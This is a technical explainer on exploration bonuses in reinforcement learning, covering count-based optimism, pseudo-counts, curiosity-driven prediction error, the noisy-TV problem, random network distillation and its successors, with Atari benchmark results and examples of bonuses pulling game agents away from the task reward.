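Here R̂ is the average reward the agent has observed, T̂ is how often each next state has followed, and n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. Apart from the last term, this is the Bellman equation for the environment as the agent has seen it so far. The last term, the bonus, shrinks at the same rate as the likely error in the estimate, because the average of n independent samples typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

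Suppose an agent with β = 1 chooses between two slot machines. It has played A 100 times for an average reward of 0.6, and B 4 times for an average of 0.4. With the bonus, A scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and B scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent plays B. If both averages stay the same, the agent returns to A after its 12th play of B. It may try B again later as A's bonus shrinks, but never more than 25 times in total, because after 25 plays B scores 0.6 and A always scores more than that.

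Strehl and Littman's theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. For a suitable β, it guarantees with high probability that the agent's policy is within a chosen margin of optimal on all but a limited number of steps. With S states, A actions and a margin of ε, that number is at most about

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 states, 4 actions, a margin of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 40 trillion steps. The best lower bound they knew of, SA/(ε(1 − γ)), comes to 40,000. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in principle, but says little about how long training will take.

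It also doesn't specify when the bad steps will happen. An agent may take a very long time to reach some part of its environment and will then make mistakes there. Strehl and Littman point out that no algorithm could avoid this.

A fading bonus leaves the final policy sound because value is linear in reward. If no bonus is larger than b, the bonuses add between 0 and b/(1 − γ) to the value of any policy. The policy that is best with the bonuses can therefore fall short of the true best by at most b/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when b = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. This possible loss shrinks as the bonuses do. Strehl and Littman use this bound for familiar actions. Bonuses for unfamiliar actions are still large, but the argument for R-max applies to those actions. The agent either learns about them or is already doing nearly as well as it can.

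This protection is weaker than policy invariance, because a count-based bonus can change which policies are optimal while it lasts. Dyna-Q+ lacks even this protection, because its bonus never fades permanently.

A bonus can also fade too fast. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus limited to β/n can give a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) recount in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. After 100 tries, 1/√n is 0.1 but 1/n is only 0.01, so an agent may give up on a good action after some early bad luck. Kolter and Ng's own algorithm, from *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, meets a different standard, soon performing almost as well as the ideal Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward given its beliefs about which environment it is in.

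### Counting states that never repeat

Visit counts are of little use in a video game because the exact same screen seldom appears twice. Nearly every screen would have a count of zero, even one that differed from a familiar screen only in the position of a cloud. Bellemare and colleagues solved this with pseudo-counts, which they derive from a density model. The model assigns each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far, with higher probabilities for screens that resemble them.

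When a screen appears, the agent records its probability ρ under the model, trains the model on that screen once, and records the new probability, ρ′. The less familiar the screen was, the more this extra example raises its probability, and the probability of a common screen hardly changes. The logarithm of the ratio ρ′/ρ is the prediction gain.

To turn the rise into a count, suppose the model had been counting all along. It would have seen this screen N times out of n, and now N + 1 times out of n + 1:

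ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.989/0.001, or about 10. With β = 1, the bonus 1/√N is about 0.32. The prediction gain is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0011 adds the same amount but multiplies the probability by eleven, so the pseudo-count is about 0.1 and the bonus is about 3.2.

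In their experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when the count N is zero. They checked the counts in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the real count, though it was only a fraction of that count.

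The method depends on how the density model learns. If training on a screen lowered that screen's probability, its count would be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory also requires the model's rate of learning to fall over time. If a simple model instead always moved each probability 1% of the way towards the latest observation, the equations would give n = 99 however long it had been training. A state that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience would then keep a pseudo-count of about 10, and its bonus would never fade.

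Pseudo-counts made the biggest difference in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most earlier agents averaged close to zero points. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with the bonus regularly got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One of the five runs consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, a record in 2016, although OpenAI puts the method's average at about 3,700. Starting with high value estimates, the other classic form of optimism, helped in *Freeway* but did about as well as plain DQN in the other four hard games tested.

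Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to A3C, which trains a policy and a value estimate side by side, and tested it on 60 Atari games. With the bonus, the number of games in which the agent failed to score at least 50% more than random play fell from 15 to 10.

Later methods changed what the agent counts. Some grouped similar states using hash tables and counted visits to each group. Another, which Amin and colleagues describe, computed pseudo-counts from state features. All of these methods depend on a choice about which differences between states matter, and the agent gets no bonus for differences that are left out.

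### Prediction error as a reward

A designer can measure how well the agent predicts something instead of how often the agent has seen it. In 1990, Schmidhuber proposed training a "world model" to predict the next observation and rewarding the agent whenever the model was wrong. As the model learns about one part of the environment, its errors there shrink, and so does the reward. The agent gets "bored" (Schmidhuber, 1991, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*) and moves on to something it cannot yet predict.

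*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of leaves moving in a breeze to show the problem with predicting raw images. No model will predict every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves have no effect on it. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to predict only what it can control or what can affect it.

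Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module contains two models that share a set of features φ(s), a list of numbers that a network computes from the screen. The inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training it shapes the features, which need to contain only information that helps identify the action. The forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). The reward is its squared error, scaled by a constant η:

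r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Leaves that move the same way whatever the agent does don't help the inverse model predict the agent's actions, so training does not favor features that encode them.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze of nine rooms built on the game *Doom*, where the only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. When agents started about 270 steps from the vest, those trained with A3C alone never found it, while those with the curiosity module learned to find it every time. When the shortest route was 350 steps, agents with the module achieved a perfect score in two-thirds of runs, but each method had only three runs. Agents given random noise as a bonus never found the vest, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding an unpredictable reward.

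In another test, white noise covered 40% of the image. The curious agents still got a perfect score, while agents that predicted pixels did much worse than without the noise. This supports the claim that the features filter out irrelevant detail, at least when the agent cannot control it.

### Agents with no task reward

Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. It got through about 30% of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It never got past a pit further on, which required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

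In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) extended this to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They removed the task reward and also hid the end of each episode from the learner, because that signal can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. With the signal hidden, losing the last life just returned the agent to the familiar start of the game.

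The curious agents still outscored random play in 70% of the Atari games when they used features from a fixed random network, and in 75% with features from an inverse model. In *Breakout*, broken bricks leave patterns that are hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors also earns points. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with a larger training batch discovered 11 levels.

Beating random play is a weak test, and in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works as well as it does because game designers reward players with new things to see as they progress. If so, the results reflect game design as much as curiosity, and there is less reason to expect curiosity to match the reward in tasks that nobody designed to be interesting.

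An exploration bonus can also match the intended task by accident. OpenAI reports that a curiosity-driven agent learned to play *Bowling* better than agents trained on the game's clipped score rewards. Its researchers think the agent was attracted to the scoreboard's hard-to-predict flashing after a strike. The same bonus might have taught the agent to miss if the scoreboard had flashed after misses instead.

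In *Pong*, curiosity is a misspecified proxy for winning because it rewards a long rally more than a quick victory. When a curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew longer until they broke the game's emulator and the screen began cycling through random colours. OpenAI reports that the agent also tried to prolong the game rather than win when it played against the built-in opponent.

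The argument that a fading curiosity bonus is safe holds only if a task reward remains to guide the agent. Pathak and colleagues moved their *Mario* agent from the first level to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training on curiosity alone, the distance fell to 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass and could already predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

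A small curiosity bonus can help when added to a task reward. Burda and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.01 to the score in five Atari games with sparse rewards, and it improved results in four. They also built a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 at the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

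### The noisy TV

Prediction error falls with experience only if the agent can learn to predict what happens. If a television switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button, the agent can't predict the next channel, however much it learns about the television. In this situation, known as the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for prediction error may keep pressing the button because the reward never runs out.

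A common measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If pressing a button switches to one of ten equally likely channels, even a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.1, so every press brings a bonus of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Walking down a familiar corridor brings no bonus. Even if the bonus is weighted by 0.01, pressing the button forever at γ = 0.99 has a discounted return of 0.023/(1 − 0.99), or 2.3, which is more than a goal reward of 1.

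Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the agent an extra action to change the channel. This drastically slowed learning with both random features and inverse-model features, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

Inverse-model features worked despite white noise in Pathak and colleagues' test, but the agent had no control over that noise. Here, the agent changes the channel by pressing a button, so the inverse model can use the picture to predict that action, and training can therefore add the picture to its features. Filtering out what the agent cannot influence does not remove randomness that the agent causes.

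Burda and colleagues note that an agent faces the same problem even without real randomness if its model is too simple to learn the pattern, or if it cannot see the information it needs. They did not observe the problem in their game experiments, but researchers often add randomness to games with "sticky actions" to stop agents from memorising them. Sticky actions sometimes repeat the agent's previous action in place of its new one. OpenAI found that sticky actions made the moves between rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* unpredictable.

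Visit counts can also reward an agent for watching noise. Pathak and colleagues point out that every frame of static on a screen is new, so an agent that counts exact images will always find static unfamiliar. Pseudo-counts avoid this problem only if the density model treats different frames of static as similar.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber had identified the flaw by 1991, when he noted that his earlier agent would focus on the parts of an environment that are inherently unpredictable. His solution was to reward improvement:

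reward = expected error before learning − expected error after learning

Another press leaves the television's expected surprise at 2.3, so the reward is zero. If a new corridor's expected error falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the agent receives a reward of 0.2. The reward disappears when the agent has learned all it can, even if some error remains.

He tested the idea in a world of 100 states, some of which responded at random and others predictably. The agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could improve. The model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

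Rewarding improvement in the world model's predictions requires a way to measure it. A single prediction may be better or worse than the last by chance, so comparing two raw errors is unreliable. Schmidhuber therefore trained an additional network to estimate the world model's expected error and based the reward on changes in that estimate. The reward is only as good as this second network, which has to keep up with a changing model. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and used prediction error in a restricted set of features instead.

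Prediction gain partly avoids this problem, since it measures how much a density model improves after one more observation and is easy to compute. But Bellemare and colleagues proved that prediction gain is never more than 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. In the earlier example, it was 0.095, just under the bound of 1/9.89, or 0.101. When pseudo-counts match real counts, Kolter and Ng's result implies that a bonus proportional to prediction gain shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues therefore converted the gain into a count and used a 1/√N bonus, which shrinks more slowly.

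Another approach keeps prediction error as the reward but has the agent predict something deterministic, such as the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network.

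## Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for reaching screens on which one neural network cannot yet predict the output of another. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a prediction-error bonus designed to avoid the noisy-TV problem.

### The bonus and the training loop

Both networks receive the same screen, x. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns the screen into a list of numbers, f(x), which mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent encounters and adjusts its own output, f̂(x), to match. The bonus is the squared distance between the two:

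i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is low for familiar screens and high for unfamiliar ones. The method's name comes from distillation, the term for training one network to copy another.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. A random agent plays briefly to provide a first estimate of each pixel's mean and standard deviation.
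2. The current policy plays 128 steps in each of 128 copies of the game. After every step, the program records the task reward and computes the bonus from the new screen.
3. The program divides the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return.
4. It works out how much better or worse each action did than expected, separately for task reward and bonus, and adds the two results.
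5. PPO updates the policy with these sums, and the predictor trains on a quarter of the same screens. The program then returns to step 2.

Before a screen enters either network, the program subtracts each pixel's running mean, divides by its standard deviation and clips the result to the range −5 to 5. This normalization is necessary because the target's frozen weights cannot adapt to the brightness or contrast of a particular game. Without it, the target's output might barely differ between screens, and the predictor's error would then be small even on new ones.

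Step 3 rescales the bonus, whose size varies greatly between games and over the course of training, so that the same settings work everywhere. But a bonus that stays on a constant scale cannot fade, and fading protects the final policy. Rescaling by a running estimate only partly cancels the fading, because the estimate still includes the large early errors.

### Two returns with different rules

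Burda and colleagues gave the policy's network two value heads. One, V_E, estimates future task reward, and the other, V_I, estimates the future bonus. Their sum is the value of a state. The estimate can be split this way because value is linear in reward, and the split lets each kind of reward have its own discount factor and its own rule for when a run ends.

Random network distillation uses a discount factor of 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value at 0.999 but only 5% at 0.99. Raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but also raising the bonus discount factor to 0.999 made them worse.

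The bonus return also continues past "game over", as though the next game were part of the same run. Burda and colleagues compare the agent to a player attempting a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room. If death ended all future reward, the jump might look too risky. For a curious player, the real loss from dying is the time it takes to get back through parts of the game that are no longer interesting.

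Task returns must stop at death, or the agent could collect an early reward, die and repeat. Suppose it can earn 1 after 100 steps and then die immediately, or play on and earn another 1 every 300 steps. If returns continue past death, dying and restarting is worth about 9.5 at a discount factor of 0.999, and playing on is worth about 3.5. If returns stop at death, dying after the first reward is worth only 0.9. The exploration bonus is less vulnerable to this loop because the opening screens soon become familiar, while an early task reward keeps the same value each time.

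OpenAI's researchers once introduced this fault by accident, when a bug set an array to zero and so task returns continued to count rewards after the agent died. They found the bug only after noticing that the estimated task value rose and fell in a suspiciously regular cycle.

When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, agents whose bonus returns continued past death found the most rooms, and one run found 21 of the 24 on the first level. When they added task reward, continuing the bonus returns past death still led to more rooms but not to higher average scores. Using separate value heads for the two returns brought no benefit when both returns stopped at death.

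### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

Burda and colleagues give four reasons why a network's prediction can be wrong. The network may have been trained on too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The network may lack necessary information or be too simple to represent the answer. Finally, training may fail to find the best predictor the network could represent.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of similar training examples. RND removes randomness as a source of error, because the target always gives the same output for the same screen. It also removes errors from missing information or an overly simple model, because the predictor receives the same input as the target and has the same architecture. Imperfect training can still cause errors. OpenAI calls RND immune to the noisy-TV problem, which is fair if the television has a limited set of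 channels, since the predictor can learn every picture. Static that never repeats could still produce large errors, just as it makes every screen count as new under exact visit counts.

To check that the error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros, which stood for familiar states, and one other digit, which stood for a rarely visited state. They varied the proportions but not the total number of images, then measured the error on new images of the other digit. The error fell with more training examples of that digit.

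The test also addressed the objection that a predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly. It would then make no errors anywhere, so the bonus would vanish even in places the agent had never been. Burda and colleagues took the result as evidence that standard training methods do not generalise this far.

### Results on Atari games

Burda and colleagues compared RND with plain PPO on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. They also built a version of their agent with a dynamics bonus, where the predictor receives the current screen and action and predicts the target's output for the next screen. Most runs lasted about two billion frames, or roughly a year of continuous play. The table gives average final scores.

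| Game | RND | Plain PPO | Dynamics bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was a record for an agent without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The previous best, the pseudo-count agent from 2016, averaged less than half as much. But RND made no clear difference on *Gravitar* or *Solaris*, and earlier methods had scored much higher on *Solaris* and *Private Eye*. In *Pitfall!*, no agent found any positive reward.

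Running more copies of the game in parallel raised the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which reached 10,070 with 1,024 copies. Every run at that scale found 20 to 22 rooms. Burda and colleagues kept the predictor's training batches the same size as in smaller runs so that the bonus would not fade faster. This gave the policy more experience to learn the way to a new place before the bonus there disappeared. In a longer experiment with 32 copies, the average score was 7,570, but one of the ten runs found all 24 rooms and completed the first level, with a best score of 17,500.

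Averages over a few runs are unreliable in this game. Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new random seeds and got results that differed widely from those of the original five. They suggest that a run's outcome depends heavily on a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

### Shuttling, skulls and keys

The dynamics agent scored only 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it eventually moved back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions repeated its previous action 25% of the time, so at the edge of a room it could not predict whether its next step would take it across. Suppose it crosses with probability 0.75. The best prediction is then a weighted average of the two rooms' features, and its expected squared error is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, times the squared distance between those features. More training cannot reduce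 this error. RND's predictor receives the screen that appeared, so its error is small once both rooms are familiar. The dynamics agent behaved similarly in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

Randomness does not explain the whole difference. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus based on a network's error in reconstructing the current screen, which is another prediction problem with a fixed answer. This bonus beat plain PPO in *Montezuma's Revenge* but did worse than RND.

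After collecting all the task rewards they could reliably get, RND agents often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls". They suggested that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the bonus high. Rescaling the bonus may also have prolonged the behavior.

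The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* also contains a problem that RND agents almost never solved. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The final room lies behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated decisions over a long time.

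### What the error measures

A common way to measure a network's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Where their predictions differ, the data does not determine the answer. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, in an idealised case, RND measures the same uncertainty with only one trained network.

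They study infinitely wide networks, whose behaviour under training has an exact formula. Let e₀ be the difference between predictor and target before training, and let X be the set of training screens. After training, the error on a screen x is

e(x) = e₀(x) − w(x) · e₀(X)

The weights w(x) depend on the architecture and on how x relates to each training screen. They give the part of the initial difference at x that training on the other screens removes. In an ensemble, a trained network that started as f₀ differs from the ensemble's average by

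d(x) = f₀(x) − w(x) · f₀(X)

The two formulas are identical except for their starting functions. An ensemble member starts as one random network, while e₀ is the difference between two independent random networks and so has twice the variance. The expected squared RND error is therefore twice the ensemble's variance. Zanger and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they first state the result, but their proof sketch divides by two, and their later theorem for networks with several outputs includes the factor. It makes no difference to an RND agent, because dividing the bonus by its scale cancels the factor.

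The later theorem also shows that one pair of networks with K outputs can be as reliable as an ensemble of K + 1 separately trained networks, because half the pair's average squared error has the same distribution as the variance measured from the ensemble. In small experiments, the gap between RND errors and ensemble variances shrank sharply as the networks became wider. Zanger and colleagues also designed a different target that makes the errors match the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian calculation.

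The proof assumes a fixed set of training data, but an RND agent's data changes as it explores. The proof also assumes that the networks do not learn new features, whereas practical networks do. It is still unknown how closely the equivalence holds in a real agent.

Even if the prediction error exactly matched ensemble variance, it could still be small in unvisited places, because networks trained on the same data can give similar outputs there. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* with data points arranged in a circle. The trained predictor's errors were low in the empty middle and overlapped with its errors on the circle. This is a milder form of the failure that the digit test seemed to rule out.

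They explain it by splitting the target's output into patterns of variation across the training data. Each pattern contributes to the remaining error in proportion to

(λ / (λᵢ + λ))² · qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the amount of variation in the target that follows pattern i, λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns that pattern, and λ is a small constant that limits how closely the predictor fits the data. An easy pattern adds almost nothing, however strongly it appears in the target. If λ = 1 and λᵢ = 99, only a ten-thousandth of that pattern's variation remains. A hard pattern adds little if it is nearly absent from the target. When both networks have the same architecture, most of the target's variation is likely to follow patterns that the predictor learns easily. Matching the architectures ensures that the predictor can represent the target, but it may also make the target too easy to predict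 in unvisited places.

Jeong and colleagues replace the target network with random cosine waves. The designer can set how quickly the waves vary, which determines how far from known data the predictor stays accurate. The replacement improved both the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the agents' performance in Atari games and robot tasks.

### Recovering visit counts

The error is also a poor measure of how often the agent has visited a familiar state. If each visit removes 10% of the difference between predictor and target, the squared error is multiplied by 0.81 each time. It falls to about 0.00003 of its original size after 50 visits and less than a billionth after 100, so the bonus is effectively zero in both cases. A count-based bonus of 1/√n would be 0.14 after 50 visits and 0.10 after 100, which still favours the less familiar state.

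Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, call this "final bonus inconsistency". An initial inconsistency also arises because untrained networks give some states much larger bonuses than others before the agent has seen any of them. The researchers' solution, distributional RND, uses several fixed target networks. Each time a state appears, the method picks one target at random and trains the predictor towards that target's output.

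Suppose there are two targets, and their outputs for some state are +1 and −1. The best prediction after n visits is the average of n coin flips. The expected square of that average is 1/n, so the prediction itself contains an estimate of the count. After 100 visits, it is typically about 0.1 away from zero. In general, let μ be the average of the targets' outputs and B the average of their squares. The estimate is

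1/n ≈ (f̂² − μ²) / (B − μ²)

The targets' outputs have variance B − μ², and an average of n random draws has variance (B − μ²)/n. The expected value of f̂² is therefore μ² + (B − μ²)/n, and rearranging gives the estimate. The target is random again, but this is harmless because its average is known.

The square root of this estimate forms one part of the bonus. The estimate is noisy when n is small, so Yang and colleagues add the squared distance between the prediction and μ, which works better for rarely seen states and makes the initial bonuses more even. For linear networks, using many targets can reduce the initial differences by at most half.

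In tests on 100 random datasets, the new bonus was more evenly spread than RND's before training and closer to 1/√n afterwards. Averaged over five runs, agents using it learned faster and reached higher final scores than RND agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Gravitar* and *Venture*. The count formula assumes the predictor learns the exact average for each state separately. A real network shares its weights between states, so its counts are only approximate.

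### RND as optimism

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) interpret RND as a simple form of optimistic value learning. The random target assigns an arbitrary value to every state, and the predictor learns to cancel it wherever the agent has data. The remainder measures ignorance about each state, and the bonus head, V_I, estimates the total of this measure over future states. Adding V_I to the task value therefore gives an optimistic estimate, much like Strehl and Littman's, although the size of RND's bonus depends on rescaling and a chosen weight rather than on the likely error in the agent's estimates.

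This interpretation suggests which parts to improve. Diaz-Bone and colleagues' method, DEVOTE, uses several random functions instead of one and, like Jeong and colleagues' method, builds them from cosine waves. As the agent explores, different places become novel, so the networks that pursue them have to keep adapting. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of these networks' neurons became inactive until exploration stalled. DEVOTE periodically blends the networks' weights with new random weights, which kept the agent exploring.

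They compared DEVOTE with RND and a baseline in three environments without task reward. The baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that explores only by varying its actions at random. RND explored more than the baseline in the DeepSea grid task and with a simulated running robot, but failed in a spiral maze. DEVOTE matched the best competing method in DeepSea and explored more than every competing method in the other two environments. Removing the periodic blending hurt DEVOTE most in the spiral maze. The agents received positions and speeds instead of images, so it is unclear from these experiments whether DEVOTE would beat RND in Atari games.

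### Methods that have overtaken it

Newer bonuses have not beaten RND in every game. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares RND with a method that learns a bonus for each action's long-term value. RND did about as well in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Q\*bert* and slightly better in *Pitfall!*. In *Gravitar*, RND was far ahead at first but later fell to the other method's level. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which is rewarded for learning progress, began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

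The largest improvements came from returning to promising places directly instead of training a policy to reach them. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It then trains a policy on the best routes it has found. It averaged 43,763 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific knowledge and 666,474 with it. With such knowledge, it also averaged 59,494 in *Pitfall!*. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers first had to fix the emulator, because the score counter rolled over at one million, which gave the agent a reward of minus one million.

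*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) combines this approach with RND. The program runs a group of game copies, 32 in some experiments, with short bursts of random actions. It picks the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties by the largest RND error, and restarts dead copies from that copy's position. Scores rarely change in these games, so the RND error often determines which copy is picked. A second stage trains a policy on the best route, starting near the route's end and gradually moving the starting point back.

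Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training a policy to pursue the bonus is wasteful because the bonus keeps changing as the agent learns. Their search uses the RND error only to choose where to look next, and no policy trains on it as a reward during the search. The search needed about a tenth as many steps as standard bonus methods, and the resulting policies set records in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture* among methods that use no game-specific knowledge. It requires a simulator that can jump back to an earlier state, which a physical robot cannot do.

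## How exploration bonuses pull agents off the task, and the repairs

An agent with an exploration bonus trains on a proxy reward, the task reward plus a weight β times the bonus. Since value is linear in reward, we can calculate when the wrong policy has the higher proxy return. Suppose playing a game well has a task return of 10 and a bonus return of 20, while wandering around has a task return of 6 and a bonus return of 100. Wandering loses 4 in task return and gains 80 in bonus return, so the agent prefers it whenever β is above 4/80, or 0.05. A smaller weight avoids this, but it may be too weak to make the agent explore.

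The threshold changes during training because the bonuses shrink as the agent learns. Only experiments can show how often bonuses reduce task performance.

### One agent, four bonuses

Researchers usually tested new bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which made it hard to tell how much of an improvement came from the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared four bonuses using the same agent, a version of Rainbow trained for 200 million frames per game. The bonuses were RND, the prediction error of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 60 Atari games.

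In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND did no better than the two older kinds of pseudo-count. All three averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy exploration. In six other games known for sparse rewards, the bonuses made little visible difference, and ε-greedy clearly beat them in *Gravitar*. These games got their reputation because DQN could not learn them, but Rainbow is a stronger learner and replays surprising transitions more often, which may make up for seeing them rarely.

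On a standard set of mostly easy games, CTS pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy in every game except *Seaquest*, while RND and the curiosity module only matched ε-greedy. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. The scores below were taken after 50 million frames of training and include some of the largest differences.

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS pseudo-counts | RND |
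|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 62 |
| *Elevator Action* | 55,982 | 0 | 66,996 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 |

One possible explanation is that the researchers had tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires an unusual amount of exploration. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned CTS and RND on five other games. The best weight fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001 for CTS and stayed at 0.00005 for RND. Scores rose in the games used for tuning, but neither bonus did better in other easy games.

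The comparison is less conclusive about RND as a complete method. Ali Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus, and they note that they left out other techniques critical to its original results. Burda and colleagues had credited their scores to both the bonus and a flexible way of combining it with task reward, which included separate value estimates and discount factors. Ali Taïga and colleagues expected techniques like these to help other bonuses too, but did not test this. Their results are therefore strong evidence about adding a bonus to an otherwise unchanged agent, but weaker evidence about agents designed around a bonus.

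### How a bonus goes wrong

A bonus that never fades can permanently change which policy is best. The standard example is the noisy television. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a programmer who met a version of the problem while training an agent to play *Pokémon*, where the bushes are a natural source of visual noise.

Some bonuses are designed to last. An episodic bonus rewards the agent for states it has not yet visited in the current episode, then resets at the start of the next. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, tested one in the DoorKey grid world. The agent received 0.025/n on its nth visit to a position within an episode. It learned to reach the goal but took 62 steps on average, compared with 51 for an agent whose bonus they had modified to preserve the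 best policy.

Scale is a separate problem. Bonuses come in different units, so a weight that suits one can make another outweigh the task reward or have no effect. When Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned their four bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best weights ranged from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for PixelCNN pseudo-counts, a factor of 2,000.

Making the bonus fade creates the opposite danger, called detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising place to explore. *Go-Explore* gives the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores part of the west maze, then happens to enter the east maze and explores all of it. Unexplored rooms remain in the west, but the agent has already used up the bonuses on the way to them, so it has no nearby reward to lead it back.

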